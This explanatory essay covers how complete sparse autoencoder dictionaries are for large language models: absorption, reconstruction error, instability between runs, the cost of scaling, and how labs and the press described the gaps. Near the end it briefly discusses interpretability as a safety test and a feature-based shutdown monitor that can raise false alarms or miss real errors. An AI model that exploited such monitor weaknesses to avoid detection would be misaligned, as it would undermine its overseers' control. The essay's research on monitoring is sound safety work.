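They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when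 the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction and repeated the experiment.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones. Its measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the concept's main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

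A general concept such as "London borough" is at more risk of absorption than Havering. The "London borough" feature could be inactive on Camden if a Camden feature had absorbed it. But a Havering feature could also stay inactive on passages about Romford, the borough's main town, if Romford had its own feature. Before recording a gap, it is worth checking passages that mention only places within the borough.

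### Another layer or another token

Anthropic's dictionaries cover only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Information from earlier layers will often still be present there, but representations that the model builds in later layers will not. Training a probe for the concept at each layer would show whether it can be detected at the middle layer or only later. If the probe worked at the middle layer, the choice of layer could not explain the missing feature.

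The information can also move between tokens. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, interventions on the word itself had little effect after layer 17, because the model had already copied the letter to the last token of the prompt. A probe applied only to the last token of "Havering" might fail for the same reason, so it should also cover the next few tokens.

### Concepts with several dimensions

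Real models may contain circles like the ones Michaud and colleagues simulated. Leask and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 in which a group of features forms a cycle when it reconstructs the names of the weekdays.

In Anthropic's July 2024 lab notes, Chris Olah argues that such representations depart less from the usual picture than they seem to. Each point on the shape still has its own direction, so a probe for one point can succeed, but there are infinitely many of these directions and none is special. A dictionary with a limited number of features could place its features at different points on the shape, or have two features share the space between them.

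London's boroughs might form a shape like this if the model arranges them roughly as on a map. To test this, one could estimate a direction for each of the 32 boroughs and check whether they all lie close to a two- or three-dimensional space, in an arrangement that matches the map. A successful probe for Havering alone would not show this. A match would be suggestive but not decisive, since separate features for "east" and "outer London" could produce a similar layout. One sign of a truly continuous representation, Olah suggests, is that intermediate cases fall in between, as "midnight on Tuesday" might fall between Tuesday and Wednesday. For Havering, the intermediate cases would be places on its boundary with the next borough.

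### The part that the dictionary does not rebuild

Up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations is missing from the reconstruction, and Havering could be in that part. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the missing part in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. They fitted a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that predicts the error from the activation and split the error in two:

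$$\mathbf{e} = \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If the dictionary lacks a feature whose strength is easy to read from the activation, its contribution should fall mostly in the linear error.

They fitted the matrix on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and tested it on the rest. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They then trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part to look for undiscovered features. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and its features' explanations scored about five percentage points higher. Both differences suggest that the linear part contains more undiscovered features, but both are small.

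In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, larger dictionaries with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. A larger dictionary would therefore be a reasonable remedy if Havering were in the linear part of the error, but perhaps not if it were in the nonlinear part.

The dictionary may also contain a suitable direction that the encoder fails to activate. Engels and colleagues tested for this by keeping the directions fixed and using a slower search to choose which features to activate for each vector. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor encoding was therefore a minor problem for those dictionaries overall, although it could still affect a particular concept.

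To find where the information about Havering ends up, someone could run the same probe on the activations, the reconstruction and the error. Success on the error would be weak evidence by itself, because the reconstructions that Engels and colleagues studied were about 10% too short, which leaves a faint copy of well-represented concepts in the error too. A better sign is a drop in accuracy from the activations to the reconstruction that is large compared with the drop for a borough that has a feature.

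### Differences between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on its random starting values. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

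Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs that trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Someone with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

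It is unclear how much this applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between dictionaries of the type Anthropic used, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest has about 250 times as many features as the Llama dictionaries. Longer training increased overlap, but more data does not guarantee it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

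A few more runs may still miss many of the boroughs that the first run missed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. If every concept had an independent 75% chance of a feature in each run, two more runs would find 94% of those that the first had missed. But a borough that one run misses may well belong with the smaller group, and further runs would then usually miss it too.

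Taken together, the directions of the non-recurring features occupied much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space in every run, so these features were not simply noise. The runs seemed to be dividing up one region in different ways. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data, in which the autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual directions within it. If a new run produced a Havering feature, it would be worth checking whether several features in the old dictionary could together rebuild its direction. If they could, the old run had divided the region differently rather than missed it.

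### Recovery when the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so experiments on artificial activations are the only way to check directly whether a dictionary recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and the correct sparsity target of about 20 active features per input. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all of them in an easier version where every feature was equally frequent. Anthropic's figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, at least 65% of variance explained, is therefore weak evidence that its dictionaries found the right directions.

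Results can also depend heavily on settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 true features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input, but 23.4% with 50. A different method, which assigns a target frequency to each group of features, recovered all the features when its targets covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. With real models, researchers know neither the right number of active features nor the range of frequencies.

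*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a theory, supported by tests on artificial data, in which sparse autoencoders generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs. Rarity makes concepts easier to tell apart because they seldom occur together, but it also reduces how much a feature for any one of them improves the average loss.

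Even a good recovery score can hide gaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each of a dictionary's $L$ directions $\mathbf{w}_j$ with a different one of the $N$ true directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, all of length 1, and average the similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right|$$

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this measure as one standard for judging other benchmarks. But a dictionary with a quarter as many features as there are true directions could get a perfect score of 1 while three quarters of the concepts had no feature. The measure shows how accurate the features are, so coverage has to be counted separately.

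### An incomplete search, or no single correct set

Templeton and colleagues took the missing boroughs as a sign that Claude 3 Sonnet contains many more features, which larger dictionaries might extract. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of basic features, which they call atoms, and uses only a few at a time. If inputs include enough different combinations of atoms, the list is essentially unique. A smaller dictionary that described every input exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

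Their main theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain the $i$th most common of $M$ atoms. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ features recovers that atom if

$$p_i \geq C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, an atom must be common compared with all the atoms that don't fit, taken together. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and rarer atoms qualify.

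This guarantee is weak for frequencies like those Templeton and colleagues use to explain their curve. Under Zipf's law, with 100 million atoms and 12 million features, the sum is about twice the frequency of the most common atom, so the guarantee wouldn't cover even that atom unless $C$ were below ½. The true limit is probably less strict, because Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

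They also tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse features, the shared portion was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

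Some general features, such as one for words that begin with "a", disappeared as dictionaries grew and then returned in still larger ones. This did not happen when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Peng and colleagues suggest that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. *A is for Absorption*, however, concludes that changing dictionary size or sparsity is not enough to remove absorption, though its tests on Gemma used dictionaries of at most about 65,000 features.

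The opposing view is that there may be no complete list of features to find. Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of different sizes offer different levels of detail and different combinations, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. Whether a dictionary has a Havering feature would then depend on how it divides that space.

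*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* gives an example in which data cannot determine the underlying concepts. Suppose we observe two signals, U and V, each half of the time. In one account, two equally common concepts each produce a different signal. In the other, one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces U in two thirds of those cases and V in the rest, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces V. Both accounts predict the same observations, but when V appears, the concept is certain under the first account, while the two concepts are equally likely under the second. Only further assumptions, such as sparsity, can rule out one of the accounts.

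The 70% and 30% figures conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measure different things. Peng and colleagues tested whether the features of a small dictionary also appear in larger ones, and compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size, required the encoders to match as well, and studied activations on single tokens. Both groups found that common features tend to be more stable, although Paulo and Belrose noted many exceptions.

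The incomplete-search view has good support for common concepts, but the evidence doesn't yet favour either view for concepts as rare as a London borough. Peng and colleagues' theory is harder to apply to these rare concepts because its main theorem requires each atom to occur fairly often without any given other atom, and Havering hardly ever occurs without London. They extend the theorem to hierarchies of concepts, but only for one general concept with two specific concepts beneath it.

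### A procedure for one missing concept

The steps below put the easier tests first. Steps 1 to 6 need only the model and the existing dictionary, while steps 7 and 8 require new training.

1. **Check the model's knowledge and collect text.** Ask several questions about Havering. Gather a few hundred passages about it and as many about neighbouring boroughs, and set half of each aside for checking results.
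2. **Search the whole dictionary.** Look for any feature that separates the two groups, including features for Romford or other parts of the borough. If one still works on the passages set aside, the original test was wrong and there is no gap to explain.
3. **Train an ordinary probe at the dictionary's layer.** Try the last token of the name and the next few tokens. If the probe fails, repeat it at other layers. Success only at another layer points to the choice of layer. If it fails everywhere, try a nonlinear probe before concluding anything about the dictionary.
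4. **Run the probe on the reconstruction.** Do the same for a borough that has a feature and about as many passages. If Havering's accuracy drops no more than the other borough's, go to step 5. If it drops much more, go to step 6.
5. **Look for a combination.** Find the smallest group of features that matches the ordinary probe, and check how much of the difference between Havering and its neighbours their directions can rebuild. Then estimate directions for all the boroughs, to see whether they form a smooth shape in a few dimensions. Go on to step 7 if the cause is still unclear.
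6. **Test the encoder.** Keep the dictionary's directions fixed and search for a better choice of active features. If this restores Havering, the encoder was at fault. Otherwise, the information is in the part that the dictionary can't rebuild.
7. **Train again from several random starts.** Change nothing else. If a Havering feature appears, try to rebuild its direction from a few features of the old dictionary. Success means that the runs divided the same region differently, and failure means that the first run missed something.
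8. **Change the text, then the size.** Train the existing dictionary further on passages about London, and separately train a larger one on the original text. Add any Havering feature from the larger dictionary to the old one, as Leask and colleagues did. If the reconstruction of Havering passages improves, the old dictionary was too small to include the concept. If only the extra London text produces a feature, the likelier cause is too few examples.

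## Estimating what full coverage would need

Templeton and colleagues used their frequency curve to estimate how many live features a dictionary would need to cover rarer concepts. Since a dictionary's threshold frequency is roughly one divided by its number of live features, covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should take about a billion live features. Their largest dictionary has 12 million. The estimate extrapolates the curve far beyond the measured range, because the numbers of live features in the three dictionaries differ only by a factor of 11.

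A language model can learn a concept that appears only once per billion tokens, because 10 trillion tokens of training data would contain it about 10,000 times.

### The cost of a billion live features

The computing needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, if other settings stay the same. Anthropic's autoencoders went through their training text only once, so steps are proportional to tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if an autoencoder must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the tokens needed grow in proportion to the number of features. Going from 12 million to 1 billion live features would then multiply the cost by

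$$\left(\frac{10^9}{12\times 10^6}\right)^2 \approx 7{,}000$$

Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4: the number of tokens a dictionary needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Training compute would then grow as $n^{1.65}$, so 83 times as many features would need about 1,500 times as much compute. But they point out that this trend must eventually break. Each token activates only $k$ features, so if tokens grow more slowly than features, the average feature has fewer examples to learn from. With 83 times as many features, it would have about 79% fewer.

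The table gives rough calculations from the two companies' figures. Neither company published these factors.

| Assumption | Features | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow in proportion to features | × 83 | × 83 | × 7,000 |
| Tokens grow in proportion to live features, and the dead share falls from 65% to 7% | × 32 | × 83 | × 2,700 |
| Tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, as for GPT-4 | × 83 | × 18 | × 1,500 |
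| Tokens grow as $n^{0.6}$, as for GPT-2 small | × 83 | × 14 | × 1,200 |

Every row assumes that the threshold rule still holds at a billion features and that the language model stays the same. Every row except the second also assumes that 65% of features are dead. That figure may be too low, since the dead share rose steeply as Anthropic's dictionaries grew.

The training method would have to change too. A correct feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would nearly always be counted as dead, so OpenAI's extra loss for dead features could train it to represent something else. Gao and colleagues describe one activation in 10 million tokens as in some sense the minimum frequency for their features, although the extra loss has a small weight, so rarer features may survive.

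Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. A dictionary of a billion features for one layer would have 20 trillion weights, 200 times as many as the model, because each feature has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per dimension. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary with about 15 million live features. At the same ratio, a billion features would need about 2.7 trillion tokens, or 0.27 times the model's training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the dictionary would take about 54 times as much compute to train as the model. Skipping the calculations for inactive features, as OpenAI did, might reduce this to nine times.

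### The laboratories' own estimates

That result fits the view of Templeton and colleagues, who expected that finding all the features in all layers would take much more computing than training the model. They called this untenable without far more efficient algorithms. They had no estimate of the total number of features and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem, but they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

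In Anthropic's July 2024 lab notes, Chris Olah uses San Francisco's neighbourhoods and coffee shops to make a rough argument that full coverage would need at least a hundred times as many features. He estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If the same ratio held for other subjects, 12 million features would grow to at least 1.2 billion.

This is a weak basis for a total. It generalises from one city and assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop it can recognise, when a few broader features together might identify the shop. Olah also mentions that models may have features for individual memorised passages, which would raise the total. These features could be extremely rare yet make up the vast majority, though he considers them less important because they are so uncommon. He compares them to dark matter, and thinks it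 may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient.

OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, but did not explain how it arrived at this range. If training tokens grew in proportion to features, training a dictionary with a billion features would take about 4,400 times as much compute as OpenAI's dictionary with 15 million live features, and one with a trillion would take more than 4 billion times as much.

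### What OpenAI's 10% figure measures

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when run on the largest dictionary's reconstruction, performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure.

The older measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

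Each $L$ is the model's average loss when predicting the next token, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18, and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Fidelity is then 9.82 out of 10, or 98.2%. The score is high because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model, and almost any reconstruction is better than that. A 0.18 increase in loss is still serious, because lowering a large model's loss by that much takes a great deal of extra compute.

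Comparing compute gives a better idea of the damage, but the 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of GPT-4's concepts. The loss could come both from common concepts that the dictionary reconstructs badly and from rare ones it lacks.

Rare concepts could together matter much to an average over ordinary text, even though no single one could, because there may be very many of them. If Zipf's law holds, an average token involves about 17 concepts common enough for Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary and another 4.4 that are rarer but still occur at least once in a billion tokens. Each further tenfold increase in dictionary size would add about 2.3 concepts per token, and the total would never level off. This is an extrapolation, and concept frequencies may well fall faster than Zipf's law predicts in that range.

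### Whether there is a finite number to reach

Any total would apply only to a particular model. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active features per token, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding features also reduced the larger models' error more slowly. The fixed limit of 32 may partly explain this, if larger models represent more concepts at once. Either way, a dictionary large enough for GPT-4 might be too small for its successors.

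One might hope to recognise a complete dictionary by its reconstruction error, but the error does not seem to fall towards zero. Gao and colleagues got much better fits when they included a constant that no amount of compute removes. For GPT-4, they found

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the error as a share of the activations' variance and $C$ is the compute for the autoencoder as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the curve held that far, spending as much on the dictionary as on GPT-4 ($C = 1$) would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained, including the constant 9%. Another of their fits, for dictionaries trained to convergence, puts the constant at about 20% with 32 active features per token and 16% with 512. The limit is therefore an uncertain extrapolation that depends on the settings.

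The constant surprised the researchers because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. If it had a direction close to every possible activation, it would need only one active feature per token. Such a dictionary would have no useful features, so zero error would not be evidence of full coverage either.

Their tentative explanation is that some of the activations have little or no structure. In a test on 768-dimensional random noise, error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small's activations, which are also 768-dimensional. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. If GPT-4's activations contain noise, part of what its dictionary misses is noise rather than concepts.

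Another approach is to enlarge the dictionary and see whether the number of features levels off. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks that involve judging whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 features on it, with different sparsity penalties, and calculated the number of "effective features":

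$$F_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over all samples. Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2.

The number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty was 0.1 or more, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number was still growing at the largest dictionary size, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. The number of features found therefore depended partly on the training settings, even in a tiny network whose tasks limit how many meaningful features it can have.

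We can't infer from this result whether the count for Claude 3 Sonnet would level off at its penalty of 5, because the effect of a given penalty depends on the network and the scale of its activations. The measure also gives very little weight to rare features, which are the ones a billion-feature dictionary would be for. It could therefore level off while a dictionary was still gaining thousands of features for rare concepts.

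The count might also keep growing because some concepts have several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues found that autoencoders could keep improving by using more features, up to at least 10,000, on a single artificial concept shaped like the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. By their formula for the wasteful case, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, finding 83 times as many concepts would take about 550 times as many features. If training text also grew 550-fold, training compute would rise by a factor of about 300,000 instead of 7,000.

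Real language models show little sign of waste on this scale. Even the few nearly identical directions in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B seem to have another cause. Some of these dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead, so the pairs were not dividing up a shape. Many of the live features in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain.

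### Making large dictionaries cheaper

OpenAI's 2024 work already included some of the savings. In a TopK autoencoder, nearly all features are inactive on any token, so Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the inactive ones when rebuilding the activations and updating the weights. In theory, this makes training up to six times more efficient. They also had to split the largest dictionary into 512 parts for parallel processing, and a naive implementation could have been ten times slower. These gains made 16 million features feasible, but the encoder still has to score every feature to find the top $k$, so scoring takes more compute with every feature added.

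Both companies suggested reducing that cost with a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which only a few run for each token. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) presents one such multi-expert autoencoder. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) applies the idea to language models that are themselves mixtures of experts. In its example, a component of the model called the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. Each expert has its own dictionary of 512 features, and the autoencoder scores only the dictionaries of the experts that run:

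- features stored: 128 × 512 = 65,536
- features scored per token: 8 × 512 = 4,096
- features active per token: 8 × 4 = 32

Scoring therefore takes a sixteenth as much compute as it would for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. If total training compute fell by the same factor, 7,000 would become about 430. But no one has achieved this at close to a billion features, and a concept that several experts handle might need a feature in each of their dictionaries, which would reduce the saving.

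Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using gradients, which indicate how strongly each part of the activations affects the model's output. Work since then has trained useful dictionaries on far less text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* evaluates dictionaries of up to 524,000 features for Gemma 2 2B after about 50 million training tokens, an eight-hundredth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary. The encoder can refine its choice of features over up to 40 steps, though each step adds computation for every token. More steps generally improved results on a test of whether features separate different facts about the same thing, but performance on single-concept probes peaked within the first few steps.

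An autoencoder can't learn a feature for a concept that is missing from its training text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 million. Selecting text about a particular subject, as Muhamed and colleagues did with physics, makes that subject's concepts more common. If the threshold depends on the dictionary's training text, making a concept 100 times more common there would mean about 100 times fewer live features are needed. Selecting text helps with a list chosen in advance, such as the London boroughs, but not with concepts that nobody thought to include.

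According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, older dictionary-learning algorithms often recover the same dictionary each time, which would make the idea of a complete list easier to defend, but they generally can't handle the millions or billions of tokens needed for modern language models.

### Dictionaries since 2024

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger open models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*Under the hood of a reasoning model*). In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Engineers adapted software designed to run models quickly and used it to collect activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens in a single night. They then trained an autoencoder on those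 activations, but the post does not give the number of features.

Training a billion-feature dictionary would take far more computing time and storage than that project used. One machine with eight processors collected activations for 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines would take about six hours to process 3 billion tokens and more than seven months to process 2.7 trillion. The compressed activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes, so those for 2.7 trillion would take up about 30,000. Training the autoencoder while the language model runs would avoid storing them all, but running the model would still take months. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about three times in the 3 billion that Goodfire used.

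In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth, training dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they covered three places in every layer, but each dictionary had only about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The "millions" in the title therefore refers to the total across many dictionaries, and the same concept may have features in dozens of them. At the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently than the smaller ones. He, Wang and colleagues suggest feature splitting and absorption as possible reasons.

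None of these later projects reports a single dictionary as large as Anthropic's, with 34 million features, or OpenAI's, with 16 million. Companies can train larger ones without publishing their sizes, so it is unclear from public information whether the 2024 dictionaries are still the largest for a frontier model.

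## Stating the result and judging how others stated it

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their dictionaries were incomplete. But most of their documents gave the large numbers first and the gaps much later, and some news reports included only the numbers.

### Anthropic's wording

Near the start of their paper, Templeton and colleagues list six key results, including an apparent "systematic relationship" between how frequent a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. This accurately summarizes the frequency curve, and a careful reader could infer that many rare concepts had no features. But the researchers don't mention any missing concepts in the list, and they discuss the boroughs only in the paper's third section. They are plainest in the limitations, near the end, where they write that they don't believe they have found anywhere near all the features,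 even in the one layer they studied.

The abstract of a May 2026 version of the paper is more direct. In it, Templeton and colleagues call their suite of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The abstract still gives the largest dictionary's size as 34 million features but omits that only about 12 million were live.

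In the opening paragraph of its May 2024 news post, written for a wider audience, Anthropic announced that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside the model. The company explained only near the end that the features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. Later that week, Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In the accompanying post, Anthropic wrote that it had found "millions of concepts" in the model, "which we call 'features'". Anthropic used the more careful word in an information sheet for general readers, where it reported "many millions of features".

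The researchers did not identify and count "millions of concepts", though the phrase could easily suggest that they did. They chose 34 million as the size of the dictionary, and 65% of those features were dead. The paper gives no estimate of how many of the remaining 12 million have a clear meaning. The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the individual units of the model itself, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. This comparison doesn't show what share of features stand for a recognisable concept. Several features can also belong to one concept, as with the eleven for San Francisco in the largest dictionary. There may well be millions of distinct concepts among the live features.

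The paper and the news post also differ on what the method can do for safety. Templeton and colleagues describe a hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They add that this would require knowing that the analysis still holds on unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic wrote in the news post that the techniques "can provide" such a test set, but left out this condition.

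### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI titled its announcement "Extracting concepts from GPT-4", and the line below the title mentions "16 million oft-interpretable patterns". The word "oft" qualifies the claim, but only vaguely, because OpenAI gave no percentage. If half of the roughly 15 million live features were interpretable, there would be 7.5 million of them, and if a fifth were, there would be 3 million. OpenAI also defined features as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable", which does not promise that each one stood for a concept.

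The limitations section is much more specific. OpenAI wrote that many features were still difficult to interpret. Many activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode, and OpenAI said it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Gao and colleagues likewise noted in the full paper that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

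These caveats concern the features in the dictionary. In the announcement, OpenAI also addressed missing features, and expected that full coverage of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. A dictionary can have either problem without the other. Every feature in a small dictionary could have a clear meaning even if most concepts were missing, while a very large one could include nearly every concept among millions of features that nobody can interpret.

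OpenAI's social media post included only one of these caveats. The company wrote that the 16 million features "often appear to correspond to understandable concepts", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*.

### What reached the press

In the TIME article *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, Perrigo (2024) clearly reported the gaps in Anthropic's result. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had found "millions" of features, but that this was "nowhere near the true number" and that finding the rest would take more computing power than training Claude had. The article puts the cost of that training at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

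Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) makes the same two points. It describes the millions of features as a fraction of the whole model and quotes the researchers admitting that they had no estimate of the total. It also mentions that each language model may need its own catalogue of features, which readers might not guess from the headline.

The New York Times put the number of features at roughly 10 million. The version reprinted in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (Roose, 2024), accurately describes these features as patterns in the activity of neurons but doesn't mention that any were missing. The original article discussed limitations of the research that the reprint left out.

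GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* also gives the figure of 10 million and doesn't mention gaps. It attributes the number to Anthropic's blog post, which gives only "millions". The article quotes the New York Times elsewhere, so the number probably came from there. Ten million is closer to the 12 million live features than to the 34 million in the dictionary, but none of these four articles explains the difference between those two counts or mentions the London boroughs.

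Technology news sites reported the companies' caveats fairly closely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* reported that many of OpenAI's features were hard to understand and that the dictionary did not capture everything the model could do. It was less careful about the total number of features, turning OpenAI's statement that it "may need" billions or trillions into a statement that the dictionary would have to be that large. In its report on Anthropic's study, The Decoder quoted the full passage about a small subset.

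The claim that many features were missing did reach the public, mostly as a remark about cost. Readers of TIME or Axios learned that the dictionary was incomplete, but not the more useful finding that rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, or that researchers had tested this on lists of known concepts.

### The critics and their opponents

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomed the study but argued that it left open the main question of whether a dictionary can find a feature specified in advance. The post treated this as separate from specificity because it concerns the probability that the dictionary contains a feature for a concept, given that the concept is important. Its evidence was a comparison of the safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the smallest and largest dictionaries.

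The critic also gave an example of how an imperfect feature could fail in use. Suppose an operator shuts down an AI whenever its feature for errors in code becomes active. The feature is also weakly active on many things that aren't errors, so it would cause many false alarms. The operator could set a higher threshold, but would then miss some real errors.

A reply objected that Anthropic had listed only a selection of features. The critic accepted that this was plausible but was still puzzled that some listed features came in neat pairs across dictionaries, which did not look like the result of random checking.

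Other replies to the post estimated how many features the model might have. One commenter guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream has about 8,200 dimensions, as in a large open model from Meta, and that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of that width. That gives about 67 million features, which made 34 million look like a reasonable dictionary size. Another suggested that such a model might memorise 6 billion bits, or 500 million features at 12 bits each. The 12 million live features would be about 18% of the first total and 2.4% of the second. Anthropic has not published the model's size, and the commenter who proposed the larger figure doubted that sparse autoencoders would work at that scale.

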